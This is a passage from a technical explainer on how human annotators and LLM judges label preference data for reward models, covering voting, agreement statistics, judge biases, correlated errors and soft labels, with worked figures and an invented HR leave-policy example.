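One annotator's label is often not enough. Cohere trained in-house annotators to label agent data, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Different annotators reviewed each supervised fine-tuning example several times. For preferences between completions, Cohere took the majority verdict of at least three annotators.

How much does a vote help? Suppose that each of $n$ annotators is right with probability $p$, that $n$ is odd and that their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

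$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

With three annotators who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in $0.7^3 = 34.3\%$ of cases and exactly two are right in $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 44.1\%$. The vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time. Here are the results for other cases:

| Chance that each annotator is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
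| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

Suppose that two of three annotators choose A in the HR example and one chooses B. The chance that A is better is then 70%, because exactly two annotators are right in 44.1% of cases and exactly two are wrong in 18.9%, so the majority is right in 44.1 out of every 63 split votes. That is no better than asking one person, because the dissenter cancels out one of the other two. A unanimous vote is right 92.7% of the time. The majority is right 78.4% of the time overall, but that figure averages over unanimous and split votes, so it is too high for a split vote.

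Split votes are common. In *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence in language models, three annotators chose among four labels for each item. All three agreed on 39.18% of items, two agreed on 52.54%, and all three differed on 8.29%. Random choices would have produced full agreement on only 6.25% of items, so the annotators clearly shared some standard. However, two-to-one splits would have occurred on 56.25% of items by chance, so such a split is weak evidence of anything by itself.

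Wang and colleagues were stricter than Cohere. They collected three to five judgments per item and dropped the item if anyone had marked both completions invalid. They then kept the three scores closest to one another and discarded the item if these differed by more than 2. Otherwise, they averaged the three scores and rounded the result to a whole number.

With exactly three annotators, this procedure excludes every two-to-one split from reward model training. If two people slightly prefer A (−1 each) and one slightly prefers B (1), the average rounds to zero, and the researchers didn't train reward models on zeros. If anyone's preference is stronger, the scores differ by at least 3 and the pair is removed. In the HR example, scores of −3, −2 and 1 would lead to the pair's removal, whereas Cohere's majority rule would keep it and label A as preferred.

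Extra annotators can keep an item from being discarded. For example, if five annotators give scores of −3, −3, −2, 1 and 2, the procedure keeps the first three and rates A "much better". The final score doesn't show that two of the five preferred B.

#### When annotators make the same mistake

All of this assumes that annotators make errors independently. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote stays at 70% no matter how many annotators there are.

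Voting can lower accuracy on items that most annotators get wrong. Suppose that only 40% of annotators notice B's invented rule because it sounds so plausible. A majority of three then gets the item right 35.2% of the time, and a majority of five 31.7%. An annotator with a respectable average can still do worse than a coin toss on the items that matter most, and a developer who looks only at the average wouldn't see this.

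### Confident wording and other shared errors

Confident wording misleads many annotators in the same direction. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied this effect in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using crowdworkers and the models of the time. Two of the three authors worked at Cohere.

Researchers started by asking one group of crowdworkers to mark specific errors in 900 texts and another group to rate the texts' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among annotators was 0.94 for refusals but 0.64 for factual errors, which take more work to check.

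Hosking and colleagues then used system prompts to make models write either assertively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the annotators. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, to estimate the true error rates. The annotators missed many factual errors, and missed more when the writing was assertive. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, when in fact they contained fewer. Ratings for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, although this doesn't show which causes which.

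Annotators' overall impressions of an answer also affected their ratings of its specific qualities. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that belonged to a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the prompt didn't affect whether the facts were correct.

This research should make a developer worry about errors like the invented rule in the HR example. "You will also need your manager's written approval" appears without any hedging in a friendly, fluent answer.

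#### Annotators who use AI

Annotators can also share errors if they ask a chatbot for the answer. If three contractors paste the same pair into the same model, the developer may get that model's opinion three times instead of three human opinions. Wang and colleagues allowed web searches for checking facts but banned the use of language models, and both of their vendors took steps to enforce the ban. The ban is worth having, but they don't report how often annotators broke it. High agreement in such datasets doesn't show that annotators complied, because copying from the same model would also produce high agreement.

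### Who the labellers are

A contractor from a general labelling vendor can judge whether an answer is clear, obeys the length limit and follows from a short document. For their general items, Wang and colleagues drew 57% of annotators from the United States and 17% from Britain. They required a relevant degree for science and mathematics items, work experience for code, and fluency for other languages. In total, more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Annotators with these qualifications can check a program or a translation, but they know nothing about a particular company beyond what the prompt contains.

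In-house specialists can learn a developer's own standards. For safety, Cohere used internal annotators and specialist vendors, and trained both in its definitions. Cohere says that close contact with the internal team also helps because the material can be distressing. For code, it asked human annotators about style and structure, partly to keep the model from learning the stylistic preferences of the language model judging it.

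Specialists don't always write better answers than the model, though. In many multilingual datasets, Cohere found that people rated models' answers at least as highly as the human-written reference answers. For complex multilingual tasks, it sometimes had a model draft the answer and a person edit it. This produces more data, but probably also leaves more of the model's style in the "human" text.

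A client's own experts know things that neither group does. An HR manager at the company in the example would know that no approval rule exists and whether the policy document is out of date. Experts' time is expensive, so it makes sense to save it for split votes and for answers where a mistake would have serious consequences. But they may also judge an answer by unwritten practice, and mark A down for leaving out a rule that everyone follows but that isn't in the policy. The developer then has to decide whether the problem is in the model or the documents.

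In 2022, OpenAI described the forty contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT. Since then, makers of major models have virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training, according to an analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). Even Cohere doesn't say how many people labelled Command A's training data.

### Feedback from users

Users are the only labellers who had a real need for the answer. They can tell whether it was useful, but they often don't know whether it was true. The employee who asks about holiday doesn't know the policy, so they might well click thumbs up on B.

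A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also applies to a single completion, so it doesn't make a preference pair unless someone generates and judges an alternative. An edit is more informative, because the original and edited drafts already form a pair. If an HR officer deletes the incorrect approval rule from a draft before sending it, the two versions differ mainly in that error. But people also edit drafts to suit their own style, or because the facts have changed since the model wrote them, and the edit doesn't show which reason applies.

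Makers of privately deployed models rarely see any of this feedback. A thumbs down is useful for training only with the system prompt, documents, question and answer that produced it, and in a private deployment all of these stay with the customer. In its documentation for Command A+, Cohere makes an exception for data from environments it hosts itself, which it may use in limited circumstances. Its training notice covers inputs and outputs but doesn't mention ratings or edits.

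A customer that logs its employees' corrections could still turn them into preference pairs and tune its own copy of the model. Cohere couldn't use those corrections to train its next general model unless the customer chose to share them. This privacy attracts businesses to the models, but it also leaves the developers without the cheapest evidence of what those businesses want.

### Agreement, and what the figures hide

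Developers often report how far annotators agree as a sign of quality. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate that chance would produce, given how often each annotator uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Kappa can be zero even when annotators agree on almost everything. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use stored preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but chance alone would have given the same rate, so kappa is zero. We can't tell from their agreement on easy pairs whether they would agree on a faulty one, so the zero isn't evidence that they were bad annotators. The same problem arises when annotators check HR answers for invented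 rules, if only one answer in a hundred contains one.

Wang and colleagues report high agreement for Nvidia's dataset, with a weighted kappa of 0.890 overall, 0.857 for the multilingual items and between 0.894 and 0.897 for the other groups. The weighting penalises large disagreements much more than small ones, so two annotators who slightly prefer opposite completions barely lower kappa. The researchers also credit part of the agreement to their removal of outlying scores and disputed items, so the overall figure applies to the cleaned dataset and isn't a good guide to agreement in raw labels.

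People often change their preference when they judge the same pair of answers again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. This rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had first called it "slightly better".

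Suppose that each person has one stable preference per pair and sometimes misreports it, with independent errors on the two days. If each report is right with probability $q$, the two match with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. Setting this to 0.68 gives $q=0.8$, so about one report in five would be an error. For the "slightly better" judgments, it would be nearly three in ten. These estimates are very rough because the sample is small and the calculation ignores the option of calling the answers about the same.

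The assumption that annotators have stable preferences may be wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses often don't reflect a real preference, and that developers should check whether preferences exist before deciding how to combine them. If people have no view on which of two polite greetings is better, hiring more annotators won't uncover one.

In other cases, annotators disagree because they want different things. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on earlier work that traces disagreement to ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differences in values, and that found majority votes can under-represent some social groups. This is a serious objection to majority votes on questions of tone or offence, but a weaker one to the label in the HR example, because the policy either contains an approval rule or it doesn't. Enterprise developers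 would benefit from separating the two kinds of question, by asking annotators "Does the policy support every claim?" before asking which answer they prefer.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of rating scales and voting rules. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to prompts about gender. About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and their ratings differed by at least one point in 85.3% of cases. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did.

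The researchers then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the toxicity ratings. A model judge scored the results, with larger reductions being better.

| What the researchers did with the ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| Kept every rating, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| Kept every rating, two-point scale | 0.198 |
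| Averaged the ratings of each answer | 0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Took one rater at random | 0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous answers | 0.039 |

A majority vote was barely better than picking one rater at random, and keeping only unanimous answers lost most of the benefit. The amount of data is probably part of the reason. If raters differed on about 85% of answers, the unanimous set contained only about one answer in seven, while keeping every rating gave the models about three labels per answer. But averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves one label per answer, as a majority vote does, so the amount of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An average preserves some information about how strongly people felt and how far they disagreed, which a majority vote discards.

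Ali and colleagues measured only toxicity in this comparison, so the result may not carry over to faithfulness. If two raters notice an invented rule and a third misses it, the third rating is an error rather than a valuable minority view.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to recover disagreement in datasets with only one label per pair. They had Llama 3 70B judge each pair ten times and computed a margin from the votes. For $k$ votes out of $n$ in favour of one answer, the margin is $|k-n/2|/(n/2)$, which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. A two-to-one vote, like the one on the HR pair, would have a margin of one third. They trained a reward model to score the two answers further apart when the margin was larger.

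Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would choose each answer, to provide a test of what people in general would prefer. This lets an annotator report that they like A but expect most people to choose B. On 106 prompts with more than one acceptable answer, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On 44 prompts with a single correct answer, it hardly changed, from 0.802 to 0.799. The gain was modest, the test was small, and results on two of the six source datasets got slightly worse.

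Nvidia paid qualified annotators and filtered the data strictly. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting model on their own data and on three earlier datasets. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers despite distracting differences in length and formatting, their best model scored 82.4%, against 77.3% for the best of the earlier datasets. They trained that model only on the multilingual items, and adding the other items lowered the score to 78.5%. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the completions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the annotators or the filtering.

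There is less evidence on remedies for confident errors. Hosking and colleagues suggested using trained and well-motivated annotators, or several annotators with a careful method of combining their answers, but tested neither. More annotators would help only if enough of them check the facts. For the HR pair, the easiest improvement may be to put section 4.2 next to the two completions and have the annotator mark the sentence that supports each claim.

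## How models label completions and vote

A language model can do much of the labelling work that people do. The developer gives it the system prompt, the leave policy, the employee's question and the completions, and it returns a score or a choice within seconds. Developers commonly get such labels in four ways. The HR results in the last column are invented examples.

| Method | What the model receives | What it returns | HR example |
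|---|---|---|---|
| Judge scores one completion | Instructions, prompt, one completion | A number, often with a reason | A gets 9 out of 10, B gets 6 |
| Judge compares two | Instructions, prompt, both completions | A choice, or a score for each | A is better |
| Reward model | Prompt, one completion | A number on no fixed scale | A gets 1.7, B gets −0.5 |
| Check against a rubric | Prompt, one completion, written criteria | A mark for each criterion and a total | A gets 2 out of 2, B gets 0.75 |

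### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

The work of scoring completions one at a time grows in proportion to their number, while the work of comparing every pair grows much faster. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 65 answers to each prompt for *TaP*, a method for generating Chinese preference data. These would make 2,080 pairs, but the researchers grouped the answers by similarity and kept five, which left ten pairs. They still preferred comparisons because, in early trials, a judge that scored answers one at a time often gave similar answers the same score. Their judges saw two answers together and scored each for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness.

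A reward model needs no instructions and gives no reasons. Its scores mean little by themselves, but the gap between two scores gives a probability. In the usual formulation,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. In the table the gap is 2.2, so the probability that A is better is 90%. Reward models are fast enough for very large datasets. Cohere relabelled about 4 million lower-quality samples with an ensemble of reward models and used them in the first stage of training a new one.

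A rubric breaks the judgment into parts. Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, had a single 7-billion-parameter model write the questions, the answers and the rubrics. The model first read a source document and wrote a question and a reference answer based on it. It then sampled up to 32 answers and wrote up to five criteria, each with a weight. Where the document settled a point, the model copied the correct answer into the rubric. Finally, it marked each answer 0, 1 or 2 on every criterion, and the total was the weighted average

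$$s=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $s_k$ is the mark on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight.

Suppose the HR rubric has two criteria with a weight of 3 each: the answer gives the right limit and deadline, and it adds no rule that the policy lacks. Citing the section and using at most two sentences have a weight of 1 each. Completion A gets full marks. Completion B gets 2 on the first criterion and 0 on the others, for a weighted average of 6/8, or 0.75. If the judge overlooks the invented approval rule, B's average rises to 1.5. A still wins, but only because B also broke the rules on citation and length.

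Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.34 between their small model's rankings and those of a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini. But when they compared only the best and worst answer to each question, GPT-4o-mini put the two in the same order 85% of the time, or 82% without the source document. A weak judge may therefore be good enough to pick out the best and worst answers, even if it can't rank those in between. These extremes are easy to tell apart, which may also be why Huang and colleagues, unlike Jin and colleagues, gained nothing from comparing answers directly. However, the 85% figure measures agreement between two models, and GPT-4o-mini can be wrong too.

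### Combining several verdicts

A majority vote is the simplest way to combine judges. Cohere used majority voting, along with reward models, to score the parts of code answers that no test can check, such as explanations and formatting.

Averaging the judges' probabilities keeps more information than a majority vote. Suppose three judges put the probability that A is better at 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45. A majority vote picks B, but the average is 0.6, which favours A. This is an improvement only if the confident judge deserves that much influence. *Who can we trust?* (2026) argues that plain averaging doesn't account for noisy judges, and estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of verdicts, without human labels. *AGORA* (2026) also weights judges by estimated reliability. On 100 randomly chosen panels, its scores followed human ratings more closely than those of standard methods, and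 its gain over the plain average was larger when the judges differed more in reliability. Since the weights come from the judges alone, this method can't correct a bias that all of them share.

A developer can also ask one judge the same question several times, at a temperature high enough to vary the answers. This gives some idea of how unsure the model is, but it does little to catch mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this on LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. That model is a poor test of voting because it did worse than a coin toss, but repeated votes from larger models were also far from independent. For these larger models, a formula that assumes independent errors missed the actual accuracy of voting by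 a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar, while one that allows for repeated errors missed by less than one point.

Yang and colleagues also had two judge models debate for up to three rounds. Qwen3-4B, which scored 61.7% alone, reached 89.7% when paired with GLM-5.1. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so Qwen3-4B may simply have adopted its answers. The researchers didn't keep the raw answers, and warn that their software's handling of unreadable verdicts could explain part of the change.

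### The HR pair before a panel of three

Many judges favour a completion because of where it appears, which is called position bias. The usual precaution is to run each comparison twice and swap the order. Suppose three different models judge the HR pair this way:

| | Choice when A comes first | Choice when B comes first | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | A | A |
| Judge 2 | A | B | Tie |
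| Judge 3 | B | B | B |

If the developer had shown A and B in only one order, the panel would have chosen whichever came first by two votes to one. Judge 2 had the deciding vote and chose the first completion in both orders.

If the judges see the pair in both orders, the developer can count Judge 2's reversal as half a vote for each side. The vote is then tied at 1.5 to 1.5, so the pair should go to a person, who can look for the approval rule in the policy. Dropping the pair would also avoid a wrong label, but the model would learn nothing from it.

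Another option is to average scores over the two orders, as Jin and colleagues did. Suppose Judge 2 scored A 8 and B 7 when A came first, and A 7 and B 9 when B came first. The averages are 7.5 for A and 8 for B, so Judge 2 now votes for B and the wrong completion wins. Averaging can recover a real preference that a tie would hide, but it can also turn half a point of noise into a label, so it makes sense to require a minimum gap between the averages before counting the vote.

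In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judged pairs of answers to 194 prompts in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 55.4% of cases, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Judges choosing at random would reverse only half the time, so the order must have had a systematic effect. Counting reversals as ties removes that effect, but it also discards any real preference the judge had in those comparisons, which were more than half of the total here.

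Stronger judges are less affected by the order of the completions. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found that swapping the order changed 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts but only 11.7% to 14.7% of those from several releases of MiniMax's much more accurate M2 model. Warning a judge against position bias isn't enough to remove it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, included such a warning in the prompt, but all nine judges, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, still leaned towards the completion labelled A.

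### Length and authorship

In an early and influential 2023 study of model judges, Zheng and colleagues reported three problems: position bias, a preference for long answers, and a preference for the judge's own answers.

To measure length bias, Yang and colleagues padded answers with a fixed, harmless passage that added nothing useful. Their bias measure was 0.547 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. As with position bias, better judges are less biased towards length but still show some bias.

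One remedy is to remove pairs whose completions differ greatly in length. Huang and colleagues removed pairs with a difference of more than 100 words. That rule would keep the HR pair, because B is 33 words longer than A. LLM-jp-4's limit on relative length would remove it, and a relative limit works better for short answers. Under either rule, the judge may still pick the longer completion in the remaining pairs. A developer can test for this by adding an empty pleasantry to A and checking whether the judge becomes more likely to choose it.

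Self-preference is harder to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore looks at cases where the judge's own answer was poor, and measures how much more often the judge favours it than an equally poor answer from another model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the raw scores of ten recent judges seemed to show strong bias in both directions. Kimi K2.6 rated its own answers 1.09 points higher than other models' answers, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. They did find bias from labels that attribute an answer to the judge or to another model, which is a good reason to hide the author's name from the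 judge.

Judges do seem to have a milder preference for related models. Awuni and colleagues found that the Qwen judge favoured Qwen answers 16 percentage points more than answers from the other families, mostly because the Qwen answers were better. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared different judges on the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% support, against an average of 54.4% from the other three judges. By this measure, judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Controlling for quality with human verdicts didn't reduce the effect.

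Judges may prefer text from their own family partly because the wording is familiar. They assigned about twice the probability per token to such text, and accounting for this shrank the measured preference by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that this proves a causal link. A panel with equal numbers of judges from each family at least keeps one family from dominating. Other mixes of judges picked a different winner from such a panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

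Who wrote each completion matters most when the two being compared have different authors. *TaP* always kept GPT-4's answer among the final five completions for each prompt and also used GPT-4 to label them, so GPT-4 judged its own work in four of every ten comparisons. If both completions come from the model in training, neither can win because of who wrote it. But when Cohere's human rewrites are compared with the originals, a judge related to Command A might prefer the model's wording to a person's correction.

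### Agreement with people

Jin and colleagues compared their model judges with human judges on 300 pairs of answers. Three doctoral students, all native Chinese speakers with research interests in computer science, independently chose the better answer or declared a tie. GPT-4 and five open models judged the same pairs.

| Who is compared | Range of agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 77–80% | 78% |
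| A person and a model | 74–90% | 83% |
| Two models | 90–96% | 93% |

People agreed with the models slightly more often than with one another. This is good evidence that the models weren't labelling arbitrarily, but the test was probably fairly easy. The answers came from models with 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters, so many pairs must have had an obvious winner. The prompts also covered 724 university subjects, and three computer science students can't have been experts in most of them. The students and the models might well have both preferred a fluent but wrong answer about pharmacology, for example.

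All six models gave similar labels, with agreement above 90%, so a vote would have changed few labels. Jin and colleagues built the final dataset from GPT-4's labels alone and left combining the six models' labels to future work.

Cohere uses a panel of judges to compare Command A's answers with other models' answers for safety. The panel picks the safer of two answers to a risky prompt, or the better one if both are equally safe. Labelling training pairs requires the same kind of judgment, though this panel evaluates finished models instead. It agreed with human judgments 77.7% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55.

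Kappa gives credit only for agreement beyond chance. Rearranging its formula shows how much agreement chance would have produced here:

$$p_e=\frac{p_o-\kappa}{1-\kappa}=\frac{0.777-0.55}{1-0.55}\approx 0.50.$$

The panel agreed with the human label on 77.7% of pairs. Random verdicts would have matched about half the time, so the panel was 55% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This is respectable for a hard task. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two language-technology researchers who compared answers from similar models agreed on only 66.5% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.48. Still, the panel differed from the human label on more than one pair in five. A model trained on the panel's labels would learn a fair number of preferences that Cohere's safety specialists reject.

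### Why judges can agree and be wrong

The 93% agreement between models in *TaP* could mean that they were nearly always right. It could also mean that they made the same mistakes, and there is strong evidence that models often do.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of 71 models to over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A panel of the most accurate judges is therefore also the most likely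 to make the same mistakes.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives three reasons for such shared errors: overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts. In the HR example, any model will have been trained on many leave policies that require a manager's approval. Three judges could all favour B's rule because it is common in their training data, and the 3–0 vote for B would look like stronger evidence than it is.

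Kohli measured how much a panel is really worth. Nine judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For each sentence pair, 100 people had already given labels, and their majority choice served as the correct answer. The effective number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}},$$

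where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of sentence pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Using one judge per model family didn't help, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. By a rough estimate, panels of people contained about twice as many independent votes as the panel of models.

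The sentence task isn't preference labelling, and its correct answers are debatable where people disagree. But Kohli also tested the panel on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, where the correct choice is known. Together, the judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. The panel scored 92.7%, below the best single judge's 95.5%.

Other recent tests also found little or no gain from combining judges over using the best one. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, the majority vote of eight judges matched people's choices 47.87% and 50.43% of the time in two conditions, while the best single judges scored 48.14% and 50.32%. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of several judges did not clearly beat the best judge in any of seven comparisons. The paper also examined 83 high-confidence errors by a cheaper,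 specialised model. The median of three language models gave the same wrong answer on 82 of them.

A developer without reliable labels could still reasonably use a small panel of judges to avoid relying on a single bad one. Finding the best judge requires comparing all of them against such labels, and the best may change from task to task. Yang and colleagues found that the best judge differed across three datasets of paired answers. Kohli found that five judges provided 90% of the independent information that nine did.

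### Sending doubtful cases to people

Models can label everything while people check only the cases that look doubtful. The difficulty is in deciding which ones those are.

Disagreement between judges helps identify wrong labels, but people may have to check much of the data to use it. In Kohli's sentence task, the panel was right 90.9% of the time when it was unanimous and 63.1% when anyone dissented. If people who always gave the correct label had reviewed every disputed sentence pair, they would have fixed about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but they would have had to check 681 of the 1,000 pairs. The other 29 errors would have stayed in the data because the panel was unanimous on them. People should therefore also check a random sample of unanimous verdicts to estimate how many are wrong.

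A developer can also use a single judge's confidence. Trust or Escalate, which Jung, Brahman and Choi published in 2025, accepts a model's verdict when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the case on. The method provides a mathematical guarantee about how often the accepted verdicts will agree with people.

Cohere trains its reward model in two stages. The second uses about 350,000 high-quality samples, some labelled by people and some by ensembles of models. When an ensemble contradicted the human label, Cohere moved the sample to the first stage, which uses lower-quality data. This keeps disputed labels out of the best data, but it may also remove cases where people noticed something the models missed.

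#### Weighting by confidence

In another arrangement, people label a small share of the pairs and a model learns from them to label the rest. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used very small models for this, with 125 million and 500 million parameters. They first trained the small model on the human labels to score completions, much like a reward model. It then labelled the remaining pairs, and each pair got a weight

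$$C=2\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}-0.5\right),$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the small model's scores for the completion it prefers and the other one. If the small model is 90% sure, the weight is 0.8. If it is 60% sure, the weight is 0.2. A larger model then trained on these pairs and learned most from the ones with high weights.

The method slightly outperformed ordinary DPO with human labels for every pair, by 70.3% to 69.7%, when it used human labels for 20% of the pairs, or about 34,000. Most experiments used human labels for 30% of the pairs, and in those the method beat full human labelling in seven of eight comparisons and lost the other by 2 points.

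This is surprising, because the small models agreed with held-out human labels only 63% to 69% of the time. The human labels in such datasets are noisy, so a model that learns the general pattern may smooth out individual mistakes, and the weights reduce the influence of close calls. But the scores measure how often a reward model rated the trained model's answer above the one it gave before preference training, and the reward model may share some biases with the small labeller. Afzali and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, so a gap of 0.6 points could be chance. The result is good evidence that a developer can avoid collecting many human labels, but not that the model's labels are better than people's.

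Confidence also can't reveal mistakes that the labeller makes with high confidence. If B's friendlier tone leads the small model to assign a 90% probability to B being better, the HR pair gets a weight of 0.8 and the wrong label strongly affects training.

### Dividing the work

Models can probably take over labelling where the judgment is easy to state and people have checked the judge on similar cases. Cohere uses a single model judge to detect refusals because it found this much easier than judging safety. The judge's accuracy and agreement with people were very high. Models may also be able to label some technical answers. On 200 examples based on technical questions, Yang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.620 for the best judge and 0.562 for people. On PandaLM's broader comparisons, the best judge reached 0.753 and people reached 0.920, so the models were missing something that people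 agreed on.

For the HR assistant, software can count sentences and look for a citation. A model can list every claim in a completion and search the policy for support, which is a narrower task than choosing the better answer. People should review the pairs where the panel disagrees or where swapping the order of the completions changes the verdict, along with a sample of the rest. The company's own HR staff have to settle anything the documents leave open, such as whether managers approve carry-over in practice, because a panel of models can't work that out from the prompt.

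Developers also need human labels to choose and correct the judges. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can cut the reliable human data needed for an evaluation by more than half. A developer working on its best model is often in this position, since it may have no better judge. In *LLMAdBench*, an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences beat the vote of eight judges without that training. A developer with a limited budget would probably do better to spend it on a few thousand careful human labels for training and testing one judge than on adding judges to a panel.

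## How labels become training targets

Suppose three annotators compare the two HR completions, and two choose A. The developer has to turn these votes into a number before a model can learn from them. Different methods can produce quite different numbers, and the choice of method affects how strongly the model learns to favour A.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models turn the gap between two scores into a probability, as when the HR scores of 1.7 and −0.5 gave A a 90% chance of being better. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in a paper on ranking by paired comparisons. If $r$ is a completion's score, or reward, then

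$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the gap matters, and each extra point multiplies the odds on A by about 2.7.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layers, which would predict the next token, with a layer that outputs a single number. *RewardBench* (2024), which introduced the first widely used test of reward models, describes this design. Training then reduces a cross-entropy loss. If $p$ is the label, meaning the target probability that A is better, and $\Delta$ is the reward gap $r_A-r_B$, the loss for one pair is

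$$L=-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr).$$

A hard label sets $p$ to 1 for the winner. The loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, so no gap is ever wide enough. A soft label gives the gap a definite target. The slope of the loss is $\sigma(\Delta)-p$, which reaches zero when the model's probability matches the label:

$$\Delta^*=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| What the developer does with the HR pair | Label for A | Ideal reward gap |
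|---|---|---|
| Records only that A won | 1 | No limit |
| Treats A as almost certainly better | 0.999 | 6.91 |
| Uses A's share of a two-to-one vote | 0.667 | 0.69 |
| Adds one vote to each side first | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Calls it a tie | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose two of three votes favour A, and the reward model already gives A a 90% chance of being better. Training on the hard label would push that probability towards 100%, while training on the soft label of 0.667 would lower it towards 66.7%.

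Each of these gaps is ideal for one pair taken alone. A reward model uses the same parameters for every pair, so in practice the gaps it learns are a compromise.

### What a soft label means

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true probability that one completion is preferred over another. One way to get this estimate is to average several yes-or-no judgments, which can come from people or models. For example, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a dataset in which ten reward models score every completion, and counts each model's higher score as a vote for that completion.

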